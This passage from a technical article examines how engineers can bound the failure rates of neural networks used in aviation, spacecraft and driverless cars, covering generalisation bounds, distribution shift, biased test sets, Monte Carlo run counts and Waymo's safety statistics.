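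In a control loop, the direction of the errors matters too. Wang and colleagues simulate a 30 kg spacecraft with a 2.5-millinewton thruster. If the thrust of such a spacecraft pointed 1° to the left for an hour, the spacecraft would end up about 9 m off course, ignoring orbital effects and any correction along the way. If the error were still 1° but switched between left and right at random every second, the spacecraft would typically end up about 0.2 m off course. A test score that averages the size of single errors would be the same in both cases.

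A good controller would detect the growing offset and steer back, so the real outcome would be better than this calculation suggests. To put a confidence limit on the probability of arrival, the engineer has to count each complete simulated flight as one sample, so n is the number of flights.

### Limits calculated from the training data

Researchers have long tried to do without a test set by deriving an upper bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error on its training data and its expected error on new data from the same distribution. The simplest bound reuses the formula for the best of k networks, with k set to the number of different networks that the weights could encode. The bound holds for all of these networks at once, so it holds for whichever one training produces.

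Evans and Armellin's rendezvous controller has 4,450 weights and biases. At 32 bits each, they allow k = 2¹⁴²⁴⁰⁰ different controllers, so ln k is about 98,700. If a command more than 1° off counts as an error, then with 10 million independent training samples, the gap between the error rates on training data and on new data would be at most 7 percentage points. But the samples come from only about 100,000 trajectories, and if the trajectories are the independent units, the limit is 70 points. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.6 million weights, 50,000 training images give a limit of about 7,500 points. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%.

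The classical theory of Vapnik and Chervonenkis (VC) replaces this count with the VC dimension, d. This is the largest number of inputs to which the class of networks can assign every possible combination of labels. Leaving out constants, and for n larger than d, the bound has the form

gap ≤ √((d · ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ n)

For deep networks, d grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of layers, according to EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the full report of the European aviation research project MLEAP. The value of d usually far exceeds the number of training examples, so the limit passes 100%.

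In an experiment recounted in EASA's report, Zhang and colleagues (2017) replaced the labels of standard image collections with random ones, and the networks could still memorise the training data. With ten equally common classes, such a network has no training error but is wrong on 90% of new images. This kind of bound depends only on the class of networks and the number of examples, so it has to cover that network too. Better algebra therefore can't bring the bound on the gap between training error and error on new images below 90 percentage points, even for a well-trained network.

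PAC-Bayes bounds avoid the problem by taking account of what training did. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The analyst chooses a probability distribution over networks, the prior P, before seeing the data. Training then produces a second distribution, the posterior Q, often the trained weights plus random noise. With confidence 1 − δ,

error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) ÷ 2n)

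The relative entropy KL(Q‖P) measures how far training moved the posterior Q from the prior P. If it is small, the bound can be small even for a network with millions of weights. With 60,000 examples and a KL of 5,000, the second term of the bound is about 20 percentage points. The bound applies to a network whose weights are drawn at random from Q, which is usually not the network an engineer wants to install.

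In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bound for a deep network, on handwritten digits. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021) obtained a bound much closer to the test error on the same task, and Bazinet and colleagues (2026) bounded the error of an ordinary network, without random weights, on CIFAR-10. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report one of the tightest recent results in *Escaping Parameter Space*. They train an extra network on four fifths of the data. They also use a simple rule that gives each image the label of the most similar training images. On the remaining fifth of the data, they measure how often this rule is wrong and how often it disagrees with the extra network. They then measure how often the extra network disagrees with the network they want to certify. Adding upper limits on these three rates gives an upper limit on the certified network's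 error.

The table lists these bounds from Göring and colleagues' comparison, next to the Clopper–Pearson limit that the same test error would give on 10,000 test images.

| Work | Task | Test error | Generalisation bound | Test-set limit (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | Digits | about 2.5% | about 17% | 2.8% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | Digits | about 1.4% | about 2.3% | 1.6% |
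| Bazinet and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 5.8% | 17.4% | 6.2% |
| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 12.4% | 4.7% |

The plain test set gives the tighter bound every time. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) draws the same conclusion about PAC-Bayes bounds in general. The methods that come closest also get much of their tightness from held-out data. Göring and colleagues' proof uses it explicitly. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues got their tightest results by using part of the data to choose the prior, and Picard-Weibel and colleagues observe that such bounds are usually close to what one would get by training on that part and testing on the rest.

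An engineer who needs a number for a data sheet should set data aside for testing. The best argument for using generalisation bounds instead is that a test set takes examples away from training, which hurts when examples are scarce. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, 2021) examined this case with around 30 examples, and the sharpest test-set bounds still gave better guarantees. Generalisation bounds are more useful to researchers who want to know why networks generalise.

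### What the MLEAP project concluded

In the MLEAP project for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis tried generalisation bounds on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft skins, and avoiding collisions with the ACAS Xu networks. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues conclude in *MLEAP Final report* that the bounds can be precise for moderately sized networks, where they increase confidence that behaviour on the test set will persist. The bounds were inconclusive for deep networks. Galibert and colleagues also warn that some complexity measures based on the size of a network's weights go down when generalisation gets worse.

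The bounds available in 2026 are tighter than those of May 2024, but not by enough to change the advice. Galibert and colleagues recommend supplementing such bounds with hypothesis tests, simulation of different scenarios and analysis of individual errors. They ask what 95% accuracy means for an aircraft system, how the errors in the remaining 5% of cases are distributed, and whether monitoring elsewhere in the system could handle them.

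ACAS Xu is an unusual case because its networks have to reproduce a finite lookup table. An engineer can check every entry and count the errors exactly, with no need for a confidence limit, although the states between entries remain untested. The damage detector has no such table, so any guarantee about it depends on assumptions about how well the collected images represent the aircraft it will inspect.

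## What happens to that score when operation differs from the data?

The damage detector may have to inspect aircraft that look different from those in its test images. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions that produced the data and those met in operation. The shift may be in the inputs, in how often each class occurs, or in the relation between an input and its correct label.

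If an airline fits a new camera that produces more glare, what counts as a runway stays the same, but the detector receives images unlike those it was trained on. The first snow of winter has a similar effect. The error rate may go up or down, and nobody can tell which from the old test score.

Class frequencies can differ between testing and operation. Suppose a developer tests the damage detector on equal numbers of damaged and intact panels, and an airline then uses it on a fleet where one panel in 1,000 is damaged. In both settings, the detector finds 95% of damaged panels and raises a false alarm on 2% of intact ones. The share of its alarms that are correct falls from 98% in the test to less than 5% in the fleet, because intact panels are so much more common there. Its overall error rate, however, improves from 3.5% to 2%.

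The relation between input and label changes when the same image has a different correct answer. Suppose a network has learned to estimate distance from the apparent width of the runway, at airports where every runway is 45 m wide. At an airport with a 30 m runway, it will report 3 km when the aircraft is 2 km away, and the image may look ordinary.

### A second test set built like the first

A second test set collected in the same way as the first is about the mildest shift a researcher can arrange. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built such sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They drew new images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions and tested classifiers spanning a decade. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11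 to 14 on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 classifier dropped from 98.4% to 95.5%, which nearly tripled its error rate. The best ImageNet classifier dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, well below the 95% confidence interval around its original score (82.5% to 83.2%).

Chance can't explain this drop, because a test on 10,000 new images measures accuracy to within about one percentage point. Overuse of the old test sets is also an unlikely cause. It should have inflated the newest classifiers' old scores most, but the ranking hardly changed, and each point gained on the old ImageNet set came with a gain of 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

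They could show how much this matters because they had asked at least ten online workers whether each candidate ImageNet image showed its category. They built three test sets from these images. All three were correctly labelled, but they differed in how many workers had agreed that the images showed their category.

| How the images were chosen | Average agreement | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
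| To match agreement in the original set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% agreement | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest agreement | 93% | +2.1 points |

The headline result comes from the matched set, but Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in the matching in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Ratings from ten workers are noisy, so in a pool with many poor images, an image that eight of the ten accept is often a poorer one that scored well by chance. This made the matched set harder than intended. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each image, average agreement was 85.2% for the original set and 80.7% for the matched set. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop, give or take 1.5, remained unexplained.

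This means the classifiers generalise better than the first result suggested, but it is less comforting for an engineer who has to rely on a test score. Recht and colleagues tried hard to reproduce a distribution and still moved the score by about eight points without noticing.

### From rendered images to real ones

Spacecraft engineers usually face a much larger shift. A pose estimator works out another spacecraft's relative position and orientation from a camera image. Labelled photographs from orbit are so scarce that developers train these estimators mostly on computer renderings. *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2026) describes a standard dataset with roughly 60,000 rendered images and 9,531 camera images of a mock-up in a Stanford laboratory. Several recent networks that calculate the pose directly have mean rotation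 errors above 11° on the mock-up after training on the renderings. With an 11° error, a spacecraft aiming for a point 10 m in front of another's docking port would arrive about 1.9 m to one side. The paper omits these networks from its main comparison, presumably because other methods do better.

*Bridging the Synthetic-Real Gap* (2025) also reports that systems that split the task into several stages perform worse when developers train them only on synthetic images. It attributes this to the way different materials look under different lighting, which renderings often fail to capture. Legrand, Detry and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *CAD-Free Learning of Spacecraft Pose Estimators via NeRF-Based Augmentations*, give much the same explanation. To address the problem, they learn a three-dimensional model of the target from its images and use it to generate images with new viewpoints and lighting.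 They trained accurate estimators this way from only 25 to 400 realistic images.

A laboratory mock-up still differs from a spacecraft in orbit, and a low error on the mock-up does not measure the effect of that difference. *GAP-GDRNet* (2026), which presents another pose estimator, uses no real images and rightly states that it makes no claim about performance on real spacecraft.

Aviation researchers have begun to state more precisely which conditions their images cover. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) generated about 110,000 images of landing approaches from three satellite-image services and two flight simulators. Their ODD covers distances from 6,000 m to 280 m before the runway, sideways deviations of up to 3°, and good weather. They reserved half of the airports for testing, so the score measures the network's performance on runways absent from its training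 data.

The score doesn't measure performance at night or in rain, which some of the image sources can't simulate. Bougacha and colleagues also started with the world's 300 busiest airports and dropped those with poor satellite pictures, leaving 260. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) did test on night images, which their set of real photographs lacked. They report that adapting the training to the difference between simulated and real images helped.

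### Equal scores, different networks

A network may also do well on held-out data for a reason that won't apply in operation, a problem researchers call shortcut learning. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous, so the ink was a good predictor in the training images and in any test images from the same clinics. The ink would be absent if the classifier were used before a doctor had examined the patient.

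The ink did carry information about the diagnosis, so a classifier that ignored it would have scored worse. D'Amour and colleagues focused more on cases where networks with and without a shortcut score the same. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many networks that have equal held-out scores but behave differently elsewhere. Developers who choose by held-out score get one of these networks more or less at random.

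To measure the effect, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices. They also made 30 copies of a larger classifier, BiT, that shared their early training and differed only in the final stage. They tested all the copies on ImageNet images with severe artificial distortions and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the mean accuracy ± the standard deviation between copies.

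| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out images | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

The copies of ResNet-50 score almost the same on ordinary images but typically differ by several points on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary images barely helps predict which copies will do better on pixelated images. Ten copies of a network that detects eye disease also varied more in performance on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. The smaller number of images from that camera did not explain the difference.

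The drop in average accuracy is much larger than the spread between copies, though. Pixelation lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 56 points, and an unlucky seed lowers it by perhaps five more. An engineer should therefore worry first about which conditions the network will operate in, and then about which copy is installed. The seed matters most after an update. If the supplier retrains the network, the old results for glare or blur no longer apply, even if the held-out score is the same, and somebody has to repeat those tests.

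D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for every behaviour that the held-out score does not guarantee. Bougacha and colleagues similarly train runway detectors on all but one image source to see how much the missing source matters.

### How collectors choose images

People still choose the images for such tests, usually by filling a quota for each class. According to Goldman and Tsotsos, a quota sample is reliable only under strict conditions. The quotas must account for the factors that determine which images get collected, and selection within each quota must be close to random. The size of each quota must come from a reliable outside source, and the images that could not be collected must resemble those that were. A quota for "snow" would fail these conditions if camera crews stayed home during the worst storms.

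Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, provides a formula for the damage:

sample mean − population mean = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the measured quantity across the population, and ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and having a high value. The formula is exact for any sample, because Meng derives it by rearranging the definition of a mean.

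Suppose a fleet's cameras record one billion frames, a detector gets 5% of them wrong, and the developer's test set contains one million of those frames. Then f is 0.001, the square root is 31.6, and σ is √(0.05 × 0.95) = 0.218. If collectors slightly prefer easy frames, so that ρ is −0.005, the difference is −0.005 × 31.6 × 0.218 = −0.034. The developer measures an error rate of about 1.6% instead of 5%. The usual 95% confidence interval is narrow, from 1.53% to 1.58%, and doesn't contain the true rate.

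Meng also calculates how many randomly chosen frames would have the same typical error:

effective sample size ≈ f ÷ ((1 − f) × ρ²)

For the million frames, this is 0.001 ÷ (0.999 × 0.000025), or about 40. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that the usual effective sample size accounts for the extra variance caused by unequal weights but not for selection bias. The correction for frames from the same flight doesn't account for selection bias either.

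In polling for the 2016 US presidential election, for example, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for reporting an intention to vote for Donald Trump, which would make 2.3 million responses about as informative as 400 random ones. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India, a COVID-19 vaccination survey with about 25,000 respondents at a time was off by 37% on average, while a more carefully designed one with 2,700 was off by 14%.

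Nobody can calculate ρ from the test set alone, because it contains only frames that were collected. Goldman and Tsotsos therefore calculate the largest error that any selection could cause. This worst case is so large that it is no use to an engineer, and adding more images does not reduce it. They object to withheld test sets partly because of this result.

### Does the objection defeat test sets?

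Here, a correlation of −0.005 represents a strong preference, despite its small size. To produce it, collectors would have to be only about 30% as likely to pick up a frame the detector gets wrong as one it gets right. Even if they avoided every frame it gets wrong, ρ would only reach −0.0073. Meng gives a similar warning about his polling example, where a difference of 0.1 percentage points in response rates is large compared with an overall response rate of 1%.

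Goldman and Tsotsos overlook this when they estimate how many images a tester needs. They assume a correlation of 0.1 and find that half of all possible images would be worth only 100 chosen at random. From this they infer that a tester needs 5 × 10¹⁹ images for a population of 10²⁰. But a small sample that misses failures can't have a correlation anywhere near 0.1, so we can learn little from the example about test sets of ordinary size.

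The relative rate of collection is easier to reason about than ρ. If collectors gathered failing frames at 90% of the rate of the others, the developer would measure an error rate of 4.5% instead of 5%, which is good enough for many purposes. If an engineer can defend the claim that failing frames were at least a third as likely to be collected as the others, the true error rate is at most about three times the measured one, apart from sampling error. Such a claim needs evidence about how the collectors worked. It can't hold for a condition they never photographed, because the relative rate there is zero.

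The objection applies strongly to a detector tested on images from the web, and to any attempt to demonstrate a very small error rate with hand-picked images, but it does not make all test sets worthless. Goldman and Tsotsos would rather have engineers examine how a network reaches its decisions, but the available explanation methods don't provide a tolerance that engineers could put on a data sheet either.

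Random sampling is better where possible. A thousand frames drawn at random from the fleet's billion would measure the 5% error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, with 95% confidence, which is far better than the million chosen frames would do. Complete recordings from one site, such as a hospital's X-rays for a year, can serve as a random sample for that site. Goldman and Tsotsos warn that extending the result to neighbouring hospitals requires a further assumption. An airline would also need one to extend its result to a new airport.

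Developers can get such a sample through shadow operation, in which the network processes live images on ordinary flights while the pilots stay in control. The developers record everything, then label the frames from randomly chosen flights. Recorded positions and surveyed runway corners can supply the correct labels, but they need checking. Bougacha and colleagues started from a public database of runway corners that was usually wrong by a few metres, enough to make the labels unusable.

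The result applies to the aircraft, routes and months in the sample, and to approaches that pilots flew. If the network later steers, its errors may take the aircraft to positions that pilots seldom reached, and the cameras will then record a different mix of images.

### Adjusting the score with weights

If random sampling is impossible, an engineer can adjust the score for known differences. Suppose a test set has 500 images with a low sun, of which the detector gets 40 wrong, and 9,500 others, of which it gets 38 wrong. The mean error is 0.78%. If flight logs and weather records show that 20% of real approaches have a low sun, the engineer can reweight the two error rates to get an expected error of 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 0.4% = 1.92%. Survey statisticians call this post-stratification. Importance weighting applies the same idea to single images, multiplying each image's error by the ratio of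 its kind's frequency in operation to its frequency in the test set. The ratio is 4 for the low-sun images and 0.84 for the rest.

The adjusted score is less precise because it now depends mostly on 500 images. Its standard error is about 0.25 points, compared with 0.14 for 10,000 random operational images. The method also assumes that the low-sun images in the test set resemble those in operation. Weighting often reduces the bias, but Meng warns that it is unlikely to bring ρ down to the level of a random sample when the population is large.

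Goldman and Tsotsos object that weighting requires outside information about the whole population, such as a census, and that nobody has a census of images. But airlines have some of this information, since they know where and when they fly and can look up the weather. Bougacha and colleagues sampled aircraft positions evenly across the allowed ranges, whereas real approaches presumably cluster near the ideal path. Their software also accepts recorded flight paths, so a developer could generate test images in more realistic proportions.

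Unequal selection can be useful if the developer controls it. *DeepSample* (2024) presents methods that start from unlabelled operational data and select more of the inputs a network is likely to get wrong, such as those where its confidence is low. A developer might select these ten times as often and then give each a tenth of the weight. The estimate is unbiased because the developer knows the exact selection probabilities. If low confidence is a poor guide to errors, the estimate stays unbiased but becomes less precise.

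Weighting the test images can correct the score for a different mix of conditions or classes if the test set contains some examples of each, but not for a changed relation between image and label. For example, if all the test images show 45 m runways, no weighting will reveal that the network misjudges its distance from a 30 m one. The developer needs either labelled images of narrower runways or an ODD that excludes those runways.

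## How small a failure probability can Monte Carlo runs demonstrate?

A Monte Carlo campaign avoids the bias of hand-picked images because a computer draws every case at random from the stated dispersions. The runs are also independent if each one simulates a complete flight with freshly drawn values. An engineer can then use the statistics of random samples without the corrections that photographs need. The result applies to real flights only as far as the simulator and its dispersions match them.

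### When every run succeeds

Suppose a controller fails in a share p of all the flights the campaign could draw. One random flight succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n independent flights all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which an unbroken run of successes would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n runs without a failure, the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the failure probability is about 3/n, where 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996) rounded up. For 1,000 runs the limit is 0.3%, so the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that at least 99.7% of flights succeed, but not that all of them do. One failure in the 1,000 runs would raise the limit to 0.47%, and two would raise it to 0.63%.

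| Failure probability to demonstrate | Failure-free runs needed (95% confidence) | Time at one run per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 5 minutes |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 50 minutes |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 3.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 11 months |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 95 years |

To demonstrate a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, an engineer needs 3 billion failure-free hours, which would take one aircraft about 340,000 years. A thousand copies of a simulator that covers an hour of flight each second would finish in 35 days. But the simulator would have to represent every cause of failure that matters at a rate of one in a billion hours, and more runs can't show whether it does.

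### The 59-run rule

Counting only failures discards information about how close the other flights came to failing. The statistician Samuel Wilks published a rule in 1941 that uses the measured values. Let L be the arrival error that 95% of flights stay below. The probability that all 59 flights in a campaign stay below L is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. In the other 95.2% of campaigns, the largest error is at least L. So with 95% confidence, at least 95% of future flights will have an arrival error no larger than the largest of the 59.

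The rule works for any continuous distribution of errors, whereas the error budget's multiplier of 2.782 standard deviations assumed a bell-shaped one. Covering 99% of flights takes 299 runs. Covering 99.73% with NASA's 10% consumer risk takes 852, well within a campaign of 2,000 runs.

*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) presents a toolbox that uses the largest observed value in the same way. One test uses TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading from a camera under the wing. The simulated aircraft starts 5 m from the runway centreline, and noise corrupts the camera images. After 100 m of taxiing, it must be within 1 m of the centreline in at least 90% of runs. The toolbox required 126 runs for 99.9% confidence. The aircraft missed the requirement, and the toolbox widened the limit to 2.25 m, the largest deviation observed. Wilks's rule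 would need only 66 runs for the same claim. SAVER needs more because it uses a more general formula that also covers problems with several adjustable limits.

The toolbox's second method estimates the whole distribution of outcomes. It took 381 runs, or two hours of simulation, and gave a smaller limit of 1.9 m. But 381 runs determine the distribution only to within 10 percentage points at that confidence, so the guarantee for the 1.9 m limit covers 80% of runs, not 90%.

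### More uncertain quantities do not require more runs

The standard error of a measured failure rate is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If the controller fails in 1% of flights, 10,000 runs measure that rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. Each run varies all the uncertain quantities at once and ends in success or failure, so the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. The standard error therefore depends only on the failure rate and the number of runs, and is the same with 4 uncertain quantities as with 400. By contrast, a grid that tests every combination of ten values for each of 20 quantities would take 10²⁰ runs.

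At equal precision and confidence, SAVER also needs as many samples for a network with four inputs as for one that takes a whole image. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, rely on this in their program PROVERO, which checks what share of slightly altered copies of an image a classifier gets wrong. The user chooses a threshold, a margin and a risk of error, for example 10%, 0.1 percentage points and 1%. If the true share is at most 10%, the program answers "yes" with at least 99% probability. If the share is above 10.1%, it answers "no", again with at least 99% probability. Between the two values, there is no guarantee. The only assumption is that the samples are independent draws from the chosen set of inputs.

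With these settings, a direct estimate needs 55 million samples because of the precision required. For a large image network, that takes more than 1,000 hours on a graphics processor. PROVERO usually needs far fewer samples, because it can stop early when the share is clearly on one side of the threshold.

For the same reason, measuring a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 100 failures, and so about 100 million runs. Suppose that one combination of wind, fuel load and sensor error occurs in one flight in 100,000 and always causes a failure. A campaign of 2,000 runs has a 98% chance of missing this combination, but the combination adds only 0.001 percentage points to the failure rate. If all 2,000 runs succeed, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.15%, which covers failures from every edge case the campaign missed, however many there are.

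A limit on the failure rate from Monte Carlo runs is valid regardless of the number of inputs, even if the runs miss some cases. Evans and Armellin reject Monte Carlo simulation for safety verification partly because problems with many inputs need extensive simulation, which still often misses edge cases. Their other objection, that the points between the samples remain untested, matters if the requirement covers every flight or the permitted failure rate is far below 3/n. An engineer then needs a proof over the whole region or an additional assumption.

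Each quantity added to their analysis tends to multiply the work, whereas a Monte Carlo campaign can vary the starting velocity, the thruster and the sensors together without needing more runs. They calculated limits for a range of starting positions with two coordinates in the rendezvous problem and three in a second problem, a flight from Earth to Mars, and kept the starting velocity fixed in both. Their limits are also not strictly proved for every start in the range, because they estimate the error of their polynomial approximation by extending a fitted curve. Monte Carlo simulation is the better choice for a requirement that 99% of flights succeed.

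### Why testing falls short of one in a billion

Two 1993 papers explained why testing alone can't demonstrate the reliability of flight-critical software. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA began one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, with the enormous number of test hours required. They also argued that running several separately written programs and letting them vote doesn't avoid those hours. Engineers can't multiply the programs' failure rates as they would for independent sensors, because programmers may make the same mistake on the same difficult case. To measure how often the programs fail together, engineers would have to test them together for as long as a single program with the same reliability target.

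Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how well a long period without failures predicts future reliability. Suppose an engineer considers all failure rates equally plausible at first and then observes t hours without a failure. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of another t hours without a failure is t ÷ (t + t), or one half. A million hours without a failure therefore give only even odds of no failure in the next million. Claiming much better odds requires information from outside the test.

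For conventional software, this information comes largely from the design and the development process. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that machine learning rules out most of the established ways of getting it. Engineers who use networks therefore rely more on operational testing, even though it can't show that a system meets the highest reliability targets.

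### What driverless cars have demonstrated

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the zero-failure limit to road vehicles in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet's rate is no higher would take 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. If the fleet were 20% safer than human drivers, showing that it was safer at all would take about 5 billion miles.

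Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now driven about that first distance. Its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and were adding about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace, they passed 275 million in July.

Waymo has not met Kalra and Paddock's condition, because the miles were not free of deaths. The newspaper article *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell, and was killed by another car. The death counts even if Waymo's car was not to blame, because the human rate also includes deaths regardless of blame. With one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en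 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

Less severe crashes are common enough to measure. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate is based on about 180 crashes, so chance could change it by only about 15% either way. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, Clubic reports a reduction of 95%, or 55 crashes, which implies that Waymo had about three where human drivers would have had 58. A rate based on three crashes is less certain, but its 95% upper limit is still only about 13% of the human rate.

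Most of the remaining doubt concerns the comparison with human drivers. Waymo calculates the human rate from police reports and adjusts it by 32% to account for unreported injury crashes. Without this adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be less than a third of the human rate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body of American car insurers, found 81% fewer injury crashes in a separate study of 50 million earlier miles. But its president told reporters that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). The same article cites Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, who warns that aggregate figures can make edge cases seem less important.

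Waymo also kept changing its software over the several years in which these miles were driven. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that test miles support a reliability claim only for the software version that drove them, and that each new version needs some road testing of its own. Under a strict reading, the mile count would return to zero with every update. So the record is strong evidence that Waymo's successive versions caused fewer injuries on those streets, but weaker evidence about the next version or about deaths.

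### Adding knowledge from before the test

An engineer can claim more from the same miles by combining them with earlier evidence. Bayesian inference does this with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each failure rate was before the test. Engineers can rarely justify a complete distribution, and if few or no failures occur, the result depends heavily on the parts they can't justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, they specify only the properties of the prior that they can defend. They then use a program or a theorem to find the distribution with those properties that gives the least favourable result.

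Zhao, Salako and colleagues use two statements in their driving example. The assessor is confident to a degree θ that the death rate is no higher than a design goal ε, and certain that it is not below some tiny minimum. If no deaths occur, the least favourable distribution puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above the rate p that the assessor wants to rule out. For 95% confidence, the number of miles is then

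n ≈ ln(19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ) ÷ (p − ε)

Suppose the goal is a death rate one hundredth of the human rate. To support a claim that the vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that it meets this goal needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million. No amount of driving can support a claim that the rate is below the goal, because the assessor stated no belief about lower rates.

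The saving depends on being 90% sure, before any road test, that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a backup system simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional means, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. It could hardly come from the network itself. Zhao and colleagues' safety framework for deep networks proposes generalisation bounds as one source of prior confidence, but bounds of several per cent can't support a goal of about 10⁻¹⁰.

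By Zhao and colleagues' theorem, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. After a death, the least favourable distribution puts the assessor's 90% confidence at the minimum rate, which they set at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. A car that safe would almost never have a fatal crash, so one death is strong evidence that the car is not that safe. The method therefore requires fewer miles than Kalra and Paddock's only if no deaths occur.

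It can also apply evidence from one city or software version to another. Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles without a death in city A, and the assessor is 99% sure that it is at least as safe in city B. Then 19 million miles in B are enough. If the assessor is only 80% sure, the car needs 170 million miles in B, more than in A. This matters to Waymo, which plans to open in Madrid in 2027.

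*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that poorly detailed records can make such claims too optimistic. Its example is a monitor that decides whether to override a vehicle's planned action and can either miss a danger or raise a false alarm. The assessor is 90% confident that the monitor meets its target and otherwise assumes only that its total failure probability is above zero. The monitor then fails once. If the record doesn't give the type of failure, the failure could have come from a monitor that meets the target, and enough later successes raise the assessor's confidence to 95%.

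If the record shows that the monitor missed a danger, the least favourable case is that a good monitor can fail only by raising false alarms, so this one must be bad. The assessor's confidence falls to zero, and no number of successes can restore it. A record that omits the type of failure therefore supports a stronger claim than a complete one. To regain confidence with a complete record, the assessor must also justify a minimum probability for each type of failure.

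All these calculations assume that successive miles or decisions are independent and that the failure rate is constant. Salako and Muhammad call independence an approximation at best, since decisions a monitor makes moments apart concern nearly the same situation.

### Extrapolating to failures nobody has seen

Another way to get below 3/n is to measure how close each run came to failing and extrapolate. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes two tools that do this for image classifiers, RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) and its extension gRoMA, both of which Levy helped develop.

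RoMA starts from one image that the network classifies correctly and makes many copies of it with small random changes. For each copy, it records the highest score the network gives to any wrong label. It tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution, and if they don't, it rescales them with a standard formula and tests again. Finally, it fits a normal curve to the scores and calculates how much of the area under it lies above the score at which the network would make a mistake.

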